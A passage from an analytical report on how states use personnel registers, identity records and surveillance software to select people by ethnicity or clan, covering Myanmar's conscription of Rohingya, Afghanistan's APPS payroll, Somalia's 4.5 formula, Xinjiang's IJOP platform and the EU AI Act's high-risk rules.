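Military control explains Rakhine's rate less easily, because the army had lost 14 of the state's 17 townships by July 2025. But soldiers caught many of these people at checkpoints as they left the state, and others were migrant workers in Yangon. The figures do not separate the Rohingya from the ethnic Rakhine, the state's largest group.

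### Conscription of the Rohingya

The conscription law applies only to citizens, yet the army forcibly conscripted more than 5,000 Rohingya between February 2024 and June 2025, according to UN figures cited by the Danish Immigration Service. Forced conscription continued in July in nearby villages and the displacement camps around Sittwe, the state capital. Soldiers took some men in night raids, and those who resisted faced beatings and detention. Only men who could pay the military and camp leaders avoided service. Human Rights Watch reported in April 2024 that the army had also falsely promised citizenship.

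About 600,000 Rohingya lived in Rakhine when conscription began, so the army took roughly 0.8% of them. Over about the same period, it conscripted an estimated 70,000 people nationwide, or 0.14% of the population. That is 0.22% of the 32 million people the census reached. The Rohingya rate was therefore about four to six times the national rate, although both counts are uncertain.

The army may have chosen the Rohingya because it was short of men in Rakhine and they were within reach. Even then, earlier discrimination exposed them to conscription, because many could not leave after the state confined them to camps and restricted their travel over their ethnicity and legal status. The case for deliberate selection by group is also much stronger than in Buryatia, because soldiers entered Rohingya camps and took men whom they could not legally conscript.

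The army sent Rohingya conscripts to fight the Arakan Army, a mainly ethnic Rakhine force. This endangered the conscripts and may have worsened relations between the Rohingya and the Rakhine.

### The warning about risk scores

Human Rights Myanmar warns that the military may soon use centralised systems such as PSMS to give people risk scores based on ethnicity, inferred political views and biometric data. It says that officials already collect fingerprints, iris scans and family lineage during door-to-door visits in ethnic villages, and that the military has a history of misusing ordinary administration. The danger is credible, especially as police in China's Xinjiang region already use a platform that flags people for detention. But the group presents the risk scores as a prediction and cites no document or witness showing that Myanmar has them.

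The group also reports allegations that city cameras picked out members of minorities by their clothing. It is concerned that the facial recognition software was trained mainly on pictures of Bamar men, which could make it misidentify women and minorities more often. Independent tests would be needed to establish either problem.

In the documented uses of the database, officials look for people already on a wanted list, including deserters, and stop blacklisted people from leaving the country. There is less evidence that software finds new conscripts. Htaike Htaike Aung mentions a separate National Service Information Management System for spotting travellers eligible for conscription, but doesn't describe it in use. The role of Russia's electronic register in call-up is much better documented.

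### Why a plain database is enough

An army that has a list of people's ages, sexes, addresses and ethnicities can conscript by ethnic group with an ordinary spreadsheet, without AI. Suppose a township has 5,000 men of conscription age, of whom 1,000 belong to group B, and must supply 100 recruits. A fair lottery would take about 20 men from B, or 2% of the group's conscription-age men. If a clerk searches only for men from B, all 100 recruits come from that group, or 10% of those men.

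Myanmar's database was built from paper records that include ethnicity and religion, so it probably contains both. A predictive model would be more useful for inferring what the records do not state, such as who might desert or support the resistance.

Mistakes in the data would also matter less than in a search for one person. A wrong address may let a particular deserter escape, but officials who need any 100 men from a group can move on to the next name.

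Most Rohingya lack full citizenship papers, but that does not protect them. Soldiers can find them in the camps, and officials can treat a missing card or record as a sign that someone is Rohingya.

Officials can also sort people before they consult the database. The driver's assistant later told the passenger near Mawlamyine that the policeman had checked only young people from areas with strong resistance forces, such as Rakhine and Magway. Magway is mostly Bamar, so he seems to have been selecting people by suspected loyalty rather than ethnicity. But most people from Rakhine belong to ethnic minorities, so for them the effect would be much the same as selection by ethnicity.

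## Afghanistan and Somalia: tribe and clan in army records and appointments

Afghanistan's former government recorded its soldiers' ethnicity, relatives and referees in a payroll database that the United States paid for. In August 2021 the Taliban took over the ministries that ran it. Somalia has divided political offices among clans since 2000, and clan also shapes its army. There is no evidence that either country has used AI to assign soldiers, but any software that allocates posts by group would need similar records of people's ethnicity or clan.

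### A payroll meant to catch ghost soldiers

For years the US paid the salaries of Afghan soldiers and police who did not exist. Corrupt officials invented "ghost" employees and collected their pay, and some people who carried cash from banks to the troops could divert it, according to the US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019). The Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS) was supposed to prevent this by giving each real person one record, tied to their fingerprints and irises, and calculating their pay automatically. The US military ordered it from Netlinks in 2016 and had spent $64.8 million on it by June 2021.

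Each profile had at least 40 data fields. Bajak (2021), in *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban*, mentions birth dates, phone numbers and the names of fathers and grandfathers. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* adds language, ethnicity, religion, home village and details of the extended family. The system also held the names, addresses, jobs and family ties of each recruit's two character witnesses. Some of the people who recommended recruits were tribal elders, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*.

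The database therefore exposed many people who had never served. Besides revealing ethnicity, it contained clues to tribe and family. Recruits presumably turned to elders of their own community, so an elder's name suggests a tribe, and someone who knows a district can often identify a family from a grandfather's name and a village.

*DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), a report by the American reconstruction watchdog SIGAR, refers to 20 critical fields required to generate the payroll, about half of the total. The other fields were not required for pay, though some may have been useful for pensions or personnel management.

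Biometric Update, summarising an MIT Technology Review investigation, puts the database at about half a million records. A senior security official of the fallen government told Bajak that it covered more than 700,000 people and went back 40 years. Both figures exceed the 382,000 army and police posts authorised for 2019, perhaps because the system kept people's records after they left.

SIGAR's auditors found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones among 175,195 defence ministry records. Two records listed 1900 as the year of birth, and one listed 2050 as the year the person joined the army. The earlier audit had found that the system accepted a fake biometric number, because staff typed these numbers in by hand and the software could not check them. Two contractors told Bajak that the pay system could query the separate biometric database, but SIGAR found no electronic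 link between the two. SIGAR judged $232 million of salary payments questionable.

These faults made the system poor at detecting ghost soldiers, but they did little to protect real soldiers, because at least 95% of the records SIGAR examined had neither a duplicate nor an invalid identity number.

### What happened to the records

Accounts conflict over whether the Taliban obtained the system's payroll records. The British government asked Paul Rimmer, a retired British intelligence official, to assess the danger to about 18,800 Afghans after its defence ministry leaked details of their applications to move to Britain. Rimmer (2025), in *The Independent Policy Review*, concluded that the Taliban already had the records. "Person A", an anonymous volunteer who helps Afghans with such applications, contradicted him in evidence published in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data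 Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025).

| Who gave the account | Pay system | Biometric database |
|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon engineer, to Bajak | Not discussed | Wiped before the US withdrawal |
| A UN development agency employee, to Human Rights Watch | The Taliban have full access | Not discussed |
| A former Afghan government adviser, to Human Rights Watch | Ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and believed the US had removed the servers | Not discussed |
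| Rimmer | Handed over to the Taliban | Believed to have passed to the Taliban |
| Person A, to the House of Commons Defence Committee | Deleted remotely about three weeks after Kabul fell | Taken down as Kabul fell |

The engineer, William Graves, was probably the best placed to know, but he spoke only about the biometric data. The former adviser was repeating what technical staff had told him, and Person A did not explain how they knew about the deletion. Rimmer relied partly on press reports to describe the systems. He stood by his conclusion in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan data breach and resettlement schemes* (2026) and told MPs that the Taliban did not lack data if they wanted revenge. The committee later declined to treat his review as conclusive about the risk, according to the campaign group AfghanEvac. Whether the Taliban ever had a usable copy of APPS remains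 unknown.

There is better evidence that the Taliban used other records. Human Rights Watch's *No Forgiveness for People Like You* (2021) reports that they used employment files left behind by the former government to identify people for arrest and execution. The Taliban also told surrendering soldiers to register for a letter guaranteeing their safety, then detained and killed some of those who came. The report documents the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first months of Taliban rule, though not every case involved records.

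A former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his irises and said they would kill him if the scan confirmed he had been in the military. They found no match and released him. A judge said that fighters had looked for her at her mother's home, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. In 2016, before the takeover, insurgents hijacked a bus and used a fingerprint scanner to pick out soldiers.

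In all these cases the Taliban were looking for people because of their jobs. None involved the fields for ethnicity or elders, so the use of APPS to persecute an ethnic group or tribe is feared but not documented. Killings of former soldiers continue. The news site Afghan Paper (2026) reports that UN monitors recorded four such killings and 14 arbitrary arrests between July and September 2026, but it does not connect them with any database.

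Rimmer argued that one more list would rarely change how much danger someone is in, because Afghan communities already know who worked for the old government. That is probably true in villages, but less so for people who have moved to a city where nobody knows them, as many in hiding have done.

### Ethnicity on the identity card

Afghans argued for years about the electronic identity card, the e-Tazkira, though few had any say over what the pay system recorded. The government began the card project in 2010. Politicians disagreed over whether the card should state the holder's ethnic group and whether it should give the holder's nationality as "Afghan". The constitution applies that word to every citizen, but the word is also an old name for Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group. Many Tajiks, Hazaras and Uzbeks did not want it on their cards, while many Pashtuns saw leaving it out as an attack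 on the nation.

Parliament passed a registration law that required neither entry on the card. The rollout still stalled, and the European Union withdrew its funding in 2016. The following year President Ashraf Ghani changed the law by decree so that the card would carry both. Distribution began in 2018, over the objections of Abdullah Abdullah, who shared power with him. Bajak reports that some opponents feared the data would make minorities easy targets, as the Uyghurs have been in China, and that such disputes delayed the system for most of a decade.

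According to Human Rights Watch, the database behind the printed card holds each person's religion, ethnicity and tribal links. An official with access to it could list every member of a group in a province, whereas a guard at a checkpoint can read only one card at a time.

Some Afghans protected themselves by hiding their professions. A former deputy commander registered as a farmer, and five judges gave no profession. Ethnicity is harder to hide because a person's accent, name or relatives may reveal it.

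The Taliban have kept the identity card. McConvey (2026) reports in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* that Afghanistan has now issued 18.3 million of them. Opponents of the ethnicity entry had to consider how any later government might use it, and the Taliban took power three years after distribution began.

### Ethnic targets in the former army

The former Afghan army had a respectable reason to record ethnicity, because its founders wanted its ranks to reflect the population. Its targets were roughly 44% Pashtun, 25% Tajik, 10% Hazara and 8% Uzbek, with 13% for smaller groups. These targets were partly guesswork, because Afghanistan has never completed a census. Officials had to abandon the only serious attempt, in 1979, before covering the whole country.

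The army only partly met the targets. By about 2010 American reports put the Pashtun share close to its target, but Tajiks were well above theirs, especially among officers and sergeants. Antonio Giustozzi, a historian of the Afghan army, cited a UN official's estimate that Tajiks commanded about 70% of its battalions in 2008. Many of the first officers had come from the mainly Tajik forces that helped overthrow the Taliban in 2001.

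The Pashtun total also hid a regional gap. Pashtuns from the southern provinces, where the Taliban were strongest, made up only a few per cent of recruits, and eastern Pashtuns filled much of the quota. A villager in Helmand could still see such an army as outsiders. Planners could have set separate targets for regions or tribes, but tribal targets would have meant recording every soldier's tribe.

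### Dutch and Rwandan registers

Historians have studied how much official records contributed to persecution in two earlier cases. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident, with an entry for religion. In 1941, under German occupation, the authorities ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people registered, and the municipal cards made it easier to check their answers and find their addresses. A Dutch civil servant, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was unusually hard to forge, and officials stamped a J on the identity cards of Jews. About 75% of Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

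William Seltzer and Margo Anderson argued in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) that the registration system contributed to this high toll. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, gave more weight to the German police's control over the deportations and to how late networks for hiding people developed. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that Jews' chances of survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities. Every municipality kept much the same register, so the records cannot explain those differences. The records probably made deportations faster and hiding harder, but the number of people caught also depended on how hard the local police searched.

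In Rwanda, the Belgian colonial authorities introduced identity cards in the 1930s that labelled each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Governments after independence kept the labels and used them for quotas. Under President Juvénal Habyarimana, the state limited Tutsi to about 9% of school places and public jobs, their supposed share of the population. A 1993 peace agreement provided for removing ethnicity from official documents, but people still carried the old cards when the genocide began in April 1994. At roadblocks, militiamen killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Most estimates of the number of Tutsi killed range from 500,000 to 800,000.

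The researcher Jim Fussell argued in 2001 that no other factor did more than the cards to increase the speed and extent of the killing. Other evidence suggests a smaller role. Scott Straus interviewed convicted killers for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and found that much of the violence took place in rural communities, where attackers already knew who was Tutsi. Alison Des Forges reported in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999) that militiamen also killed people with Hutu cards because they looked Tutsi. The cards were probably most dangerous in towns and on main roads, where killers met strangers. The same reasoning applies to Rimmer's claim about Afghanistan, because a record adds the most information where people lack local knowledge.

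### Somalia's 4.5 formula

Somalis, like Kazakhs, trace clan membership through the father. After the Somali state collapsed in 1991, clan militias fought over the capital. In 2000, a peace conference in Djibouti adopted the 4.5 formula for sharing power. It gives one share each to four large clan families, the Darod, Dir, Hawiye and Rahanweyn, and half a share to all other groups combined, including the Somali Bantu and the old trading communities of the coast.

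Each large family therefore receives 1/4.5, or 22.2%, of the posts, and the minorities receive 11.1%. In a lower house of 275 seats, this came to 61 seats for each large family and 31 for the minorities. Each family then divides its seats among its clans and sub-clans, usually through negotiations between elders and politicians. The shares do not come from a census, and many minority leaders say their communities are much larger than 11% of the population.

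The formula was a political bargain, but leaders also consider clan balance when they choose ministers and senior commanders. The army is less balanced at lower levels because the government built much of it by absorbing clan militias. Many units have drawn most of their men from one clan and depended on its leaders. In *Building the Somali National Army* (2020), Paul Williams, a scholar of peacekeeping, counted clan politics among the reasons the effort to build the army failed. The American-trained Danab special forces recruit from many clans and mix them within units.

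Somalia's army also had ghost soldiers. In the late 2010s the government registered soldiers' biometric data and began paying them through bank accounts instead of through their commanders. This made it harder for commanders to invent soldiers or keep their wages, and may have made soldiers less dependent on clan patrons.

It is unclear whether the army's register has a field for clan, but one may not be necessary. A Somali's full name is normally a given name followed by the father's and grandfather's names, and many Somalis can recite their ancestors much further back. An official who knew the families of a district could work out many soldiers' clans from their names alone.

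### Arguments for and against quotas

The best argument for the 4.5 formula is that it keeps any large clan from being shut out. Mohamed Siad Barre, the dictator who fell in 1991, had favoured his own clan and its allies and used the army against others. Clans with that experience had good reason to keep their weapons unless they were sure of a place in the new state. Appointment by merit would not have reassured them if a rival clan ran the schools or marked the exams. For similar reasons, the political scientist Arend Lijphart has long recommended that divided countries share posts between groups.

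Critics object that clan becomes the route to office. A politician who wants a seat has to win over the elders and financiers of one sub-clan, and has little reason to seek support from anyone else. An able officer may miss a promotion because their clan already has its share. Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, has argued that divided countries should instead use electoral rules that make politicians depend on votes from other groups.

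Samii's study of Burundi's army suggests that quotas do not always harden identities. Somalia may differ because its clan formula applies to the whole political system and makes clans compete for each seat.

The half share given to the minorities is the hardest part of the formula to defend. The Somali scholar Mohamed Eno described the arrangement as "inclusive but unequal". Suppose an army used the formula to fill 900 posts from 10,000 equally qualified applicants, 2,000 from each of the four large clan families and 2,000 from the minorities. Each large family would get 200 posts and the minorities would get 100. An applicant from a large family would have a 10% chance of a post and a minority applicant 5%, compared with 9% for everyone in a lottery.

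### Writing a quota into software

Suppose the army used an optimiser like those that place refugees, and wanted to guarantee one clan 200 of the 900 posts. The programmer would add a condition:

number of people selected from the clan ≥ 200

If every clan has a condition like this, the program needs a clan entry for every applicant, including people of mixed descent and people who don't want one. Someone also has to decide whether to record the clan family, the clan or the sub-clan.

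If a later government replaced ≥ with ≤, the guarantee would become a maximum, like the one Rwanda imposed on Tutsi. The program would need no new data. The government could remove the clan from the army altogether by also changing 200 to 0.

Anonymous surveys or group totals from a separate office can be enough to check for bias, but to apply a quota, the army has to link a named person to a clan each time it fills a post.

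Such data can outlast the government that collected it. SIGAR reports that APPS became fully operational at the Afghan defence ministry in October 2019, less than two years before the Taliban captured Kabul. Rwanda's labels lasted about 60 years, through colonial rule and two republics.

An army that wants a clan quota could limit the danger by keeping clan data outside the personnel file, recording only the broadest category, and deleting the data after each round of appointments. It should also test in advance whether it can erase the data in an emergency. If Person A is right about APPS, the deletion came three weeks after the Taliban entered the ministries. Regional quotas would not need a clan field, but where clans live in separate areas, region would be a close proxy for clan.

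The drawback of deletion is that the army would have to ask soldiers for their clan again at the next round of promotions, and some would give a different answer if it helped them. But soldiers who had come to distrust the government could refuse to answer, whereas they cannot withhold their clan once it is in a permanent file.

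## Xinjiang: a police platform that selects people for detention

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, have used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose people for detention. In one week of June 2017 it flagged more than 24,000 people, and officials sent about two-thirds of them to camps or police cells. The IJOP is the best-documented system that helps a state treat an ethnic group differently. Most of its known rules concern lawful behaviour rather than ethnicity, and there is no good evidence that it used machine learning to decide whom to flag.

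Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, make up about 45% of Xinjiang's 26 million people, and Han Chinese about 42%. After several deadly attacks, including a market bombing in Urumqi, the regional capital, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014. It greatly expanded the campaign from late 2016 and detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in camps. Human Rights Watch used an estimate of up to 1 million detainees, while *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs* (Yang, 2019) gives an estimate of 1.8 million.

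Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform, using police procurement notices that go back to August 2016. The platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources, and alerts officials to people it marks as suspicious.

### The police app

Outsiders know the rules mainly from a phone app that officials used to exchange information with the platform. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers downloaded a publicly available copy, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. They rebuilt many of its screens and read the code behind others. The app's digital signature matched that of another app from the same developer, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019). The developer belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor that built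 the platform.

The researchers never logged in or connected to the police servers, so they saw the forms but no real cases. They could not examine the central system, which decides whom to flag. Their version of the app dated from November 2017. Human Rights Watch also corrected its first edition, which said the app used facial recognition from the company Face++, because that code turned out not to work. CETC and the developer did not answer its questions.

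Officials used the app to record details such as a person's address, job, phone number, height, blood type, religious status and political affiliation. EFF, an American digital-rights group, lists ethnicity among the app's basic fields.

The app also prompted officials to indicate whether a person belonged to any of 36 types that called for special attention. The table gives examples from the full list that Human Rights Watch published.

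| Subject | Examples of person types |
|---|---|
| Religion | Unofficial imams; people who went to Mecca without state permission; people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Earlier punishment | Anyone who had been in a political education camp; people released after sentences for the 2009 Urumqi riots, and their families |
| Travel | People back from abroad; people who had moved into or out of the area |
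| Home and phone | Households using too much electricity; people who had given up smartphones; people who seldom used their front door |
| Attitude to the state | People who avoided official activities or turned down government benefits |
| Connections | People linked to someone abroad, on the run or under special watch |

### From an alert to a decision

The platform could also start an investigation itself. One rule compared a car's owner with the person buying fuel for it:

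1. At the petrol station, a camera read the number plate and the driver swiped an identity card.
2. If the driver was not the registered owner, the platform sent a task to a nearby official.
3. The official asked about the mismatch and chose a reason from a menu.
4. The official recorded whether the case seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

The platform also flagged phones it had lost track of, unusual electricity use, and people who had stayed abroad "too long", although no Chinese law limited the length of a trip. Police at checkpoints could be instructed to collect information on a person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Myanmar's checkpoint police mostly look for people already on a list, whereas this platform helped select the people to be listed. One former detainee set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after his release.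 The police told him that the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places.

Officials made the final decision, but under heavy pressure. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and those from ethnic minorities risked detention themselves if they seemed disloyal. One official described the work in Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020). Until mid-2018, arrest quotas led the official's colleagues to detain people almost at random, including drunks and people they considered lazy. Later, worn-out officials asked leading questions to close cases. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would suggest that he had been working in the fields, and when he agreed, they recorded that everything was fine. If this account is typical, human review led to arbitrary arrests at one time and prevented some at another, without making the selection more accurate.

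### One week in June 2017

The best figures come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a confidential bulletin for four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, where most people are Uyghurs. It covers 19 to 25 June. Journalists published it in November 2019 as part of the China Cables, a set of leaked papers.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share detained either way |
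|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

Officials put another 2,096 people under surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508, a phrase that suggests they expected to detain most of those flagged. These outcomes leave 419 people unaccounted for. The figures contain small errors, which may come from the original or the translation. For example, the prefectures' totals for people flagged add up to 24,612.

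The large gap between Hotan and Kizilsu may exist because the platform flagged different kinds of people in the two places, but local officials probably also differed in how harshly they treated an alert. The bulletin told them to choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and "prevention and control" according to the weight of a person's tags, the labels the platform had given that person. Several tags could justify a harsher measure.

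The government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The platform flagged almost twice that many people in one week, in only part of the region.

### Reasons for detention

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gives reasons for individual detentions between mid-2016 and late 2018. It names more than 2,000 people, about half of them women. To check it, Human Rights Watch consulted Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 immediate relatives, and called a foreign number that appeared in one entry. The sister of a detainee, "Ms. T", answered. The platform had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from that number, and the entry recorded the length of each call to the second.

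Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, travelling to another city, switching a phone off repeatedly and being "generally untrustworthy". One man was in a camp partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the people on the list, and did not accuse any of them of committing or planning violence. About four in five of this group were listed because they were related to someone else, such as a person who had shared a banned recording.

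A second list, from Karakax county in Hotan prefecture, covers people with relatives abroad and records whether officials thought each detainee should be released. The officials also assessed the detainees' relatives, so a detainee's release could depend on how their family behaved. UHRP, a Uyghur advocacy group in Washington, points out that some of the local officials who filled in such records were almost certainly Uyghurs.

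Treating people as suspects because of their relatives can greatly increase the number of suspects. Suppose 1% of people, at random, break one of the platform's rules, and everyone has ten close relatives. If officials also suspect the relatives of rule-breakers, roughly 10% of the population comes under suspicion (1 − 0.99¹¹). The share would be lower if rule-breakers cluster in the same families. Relatives usually belong to the same ethnic group, so if the first suspects are a few Uyghurs, most of the people added will also be Uyghurs.

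### Ethnicity as an input

Human Rights Watch found that the platform collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, and that most of the behaviour the app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. A Han Chinese driver could trigger the petrol-station rule as easily as a Uyghur one. But many other rules were good proxies for being Uyghur, because few Han residents study the Quran or have a sister in Turkey.

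The authorities could also search by ethnicity. The Party committee's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reports a check on Zapya, an app for sending files between phones. It lists 1,869,310 users in Xinjiang and adds "(Uygur)", which suggests that analysts had filtered the users by ethnic group. The figure equals about one in six Uyghurs. The platform picked out 40,557 users with "harmful" tags, and local officials had three days to report on them. Officials were told to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion into "concentrated training".

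In 2017, a neighbourhood committee in Urumqi used a form that scored residents partly by ethnicity. Each resident began with 100 points and lost 10 for being Uyghur, 10 for being aged 15 to 55, 10 for having no job and 10 for praying daily, among other items. On these items, an unemployed Han man of 30 who did not pray daily would score 80, and an unemployed Uyghur man of 30 who did would score 60, with half the difference due to ethnicity and half to prayer. It is unclear whether the platform used these scores. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the American research group C4ADS, says that signs of ethnic identity are among the platform's triggers, which goes further than Human Rights Watch's analysis of the app.

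Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur, though the list seems to come from an area where 80% of residents are Uyghurs. If the rules and the officials had treated all groups alike, roughly 400 of the 2,000 people on the list would have belonged to other groups. People from those groups may rarely have triggered the rules, or officials may have let them go, but the list does not show which.

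Guards also sorted people by appearance. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority, avoided identity checks by acting like a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her card. In 2019 she forgot to pretend and scanned her card at a mall, which set off an alarm. Also in 2019, the New York Times reported that police in several other Chinese cities had facial recognition software designed to pick out Uyghurs by their features. The EU now partly bans biometric categorisation, a related use of AI.

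### Fixed rules or machine learning

The rules in the app were mostly simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate". In another example, *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that the platform had found 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times. A database query can find such people without any training data.

The weighted tags are closer to a risk score, but officials can set the weights by hand, as they did on the Urumqi form. Yang found no evidence that the platform used AI to make decisions about individuals. AI did help gather the data, for instance through face-recognition cameras. According to New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China*, police contractors also scanned phones with AI-enabled tools, and the results went into the platform.

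Fortune (2025) calls such systems predictive policing and reports that American technology helped the authorities grade almost the entire Uyghur population. This is consistent with Yang, because a state can grade people with a points table. CETC had larger ambitions. It said in 2016 that it would predict terrorism from data on everyday behaviour, and it later opened a research laboratory in Urumqi. It remains unknown whether the central system ever learned its own weights.

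Yang also argues that a state needs a good predictive model only if it minds detaining the wrong people. An official slogan in Xinjiang was that those who "ought to be taken, should be taken", and the authorities cared little about mistakes. A more accurate model would not have protected people detained for praying or phoning a relative.

### Labour transfers

Officials in Xinjiang also assign people to jobs. Under labour-transfer programmes, they recruit rural residents, many of them Uyghurs, for factories and farms in the region or elsewhere in China, and often arrange their transport and housing. The government said in a 2020 white paper that these programmes had moved an average of more than 2.76 million people a year from 2014 to 2019. It describes the work as voluntary and as a way to reduce poverty.

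In Turpan, officials used the platform to choose politically reliable people for transfers to other provinces, according to Human Rights Watch. They also drew on data from a compulsory health-check programme. The same software could therefore help officials choose people for factory work as well as for detention in camps.

There is good evidence that officials pressured some workers to take jobs, though others probably welcomed the wages. In 2017 Chinese state television showed officials urging a young Uyghur woman to take a job in distant Anhui province. She refused at first, then said in tears that she would go if others did. Ms. T had been training for another career, and her sister believes she was forced to work in a factory after her detention and allowed home only at weekends. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in *Uyghurs for Sale* (2020) that the authorities moved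 more than 80,000 Uyghurs to factories outside Xinjiang between 2017 and 2019, some directly from camps.

Chinese researchers at Nankai University wrote in 2019 that the transfers reduced the density of the Uyghur population and helped to assimilate Uyghurs. Radio Free Asia's *China’s plan to turn Xinjiang into industrial hub is threat to Uyghurs* reports that the research group C4ADS called Xinjiang's factory-building programme a key tool of forced assimilation.

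The 36 person types make consent especially hard to judge. One covers people who refuse "policies that benefit the people" without an apparent reason. A villager who turned down a transfer could reasonably fear that an official would apply this label, even if the official had made no threat.

### The government's replies and the UN assessment

The Chinese government at first denied that the camps existed. In 2018 it began calling them vocational training centres that people attended voluntarily, and in December 2019 it said all the trainees had graduated. Its embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication". The government presents the campaign as a success and points out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016.

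Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim, and the campaign may have stopped some. But mass detention could reduce attacks even if almost none of the detainees were dangerous, so the absence of attacks does not show that the platform selected the right people. The claim that people attended voluntarily is hard to reconcile with a bulletin that lists "education and training" alongside criminal detention as a way to deal with suspects.

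The UN human rights office published its assessment on 31 August 2022. It interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the facilities, and studied official documents. It concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. It also doubted that the labour programmes were fully voluntary, because of their close links with the campaign against extremism. In a long reply, China said the assessment relied on lies by hostile forces. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment.

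The government now talks mainly about Xinjiang's economic growth. The Associated Press's *China touts Xinjiang at trade forum* (2026) quotes the region's Party secretary, Chen Xiaojiang, calling Xinjiang a "vivid epitome" of China's economic development.

### The platform in 2025 and 2026

Many of the camps have closed, but mass imprisonment, surveillance and forced labour transfers continue, according to a Financial Times article of May 2026 summarised in UHRP's *The Uyghur Reader*. C4ADS describes the platform as still in use. Its study of regional government documents from 2024 and 2025 examines the data centres that support the surveillance and reports references to American and Taiwanese technology. This is evidence that the state keeps investing in the infrastructure, but it doesn't show how many people the platform now flags or what happens to them. No leaked bulletin or list from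 these years is as detailed as those from 2017 to 2019.

Police elsewhere are buying similar tools. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) studied purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus were acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). In Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live, CETC built a system with the same name as Xinjiang's under a contract worth nearly $43 million. How the police use it is unknown.

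A national Ethnic Unity Law that took effect in July 2026 could expand the use of such systems. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce rules this broad. That is a forecast, and Xinjiang enforced very broad rules in 2017 with simple software and huge numbers of officials. But those officials tired of the work and began to let people through without proper checks. Current language models could read private messages on a similar scale without tiring.

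## The EU AI Act: which assignment systems are high-risk and why

Many of the systems that states use to assign, check or investigate people are high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations that build and use them must meet strict duties, most of which apply from 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it excludes most software for assigning conscripts.

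Two benefit systems, one Dutch and one Danish, illustrate the harm that the high-risk class is meant to prevent. The Dutch system caused a scandal shortly before the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Danish system drew criticism in 2024, after the Act had become law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones, and staff checked the applications that scored highest. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

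The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after it should have deleted them. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

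The checks did so much damage because the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, from parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the costs themselves. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law, and the courts that had upheld it for years. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), found that parliament, government and courts had all failed to protect people's rights, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

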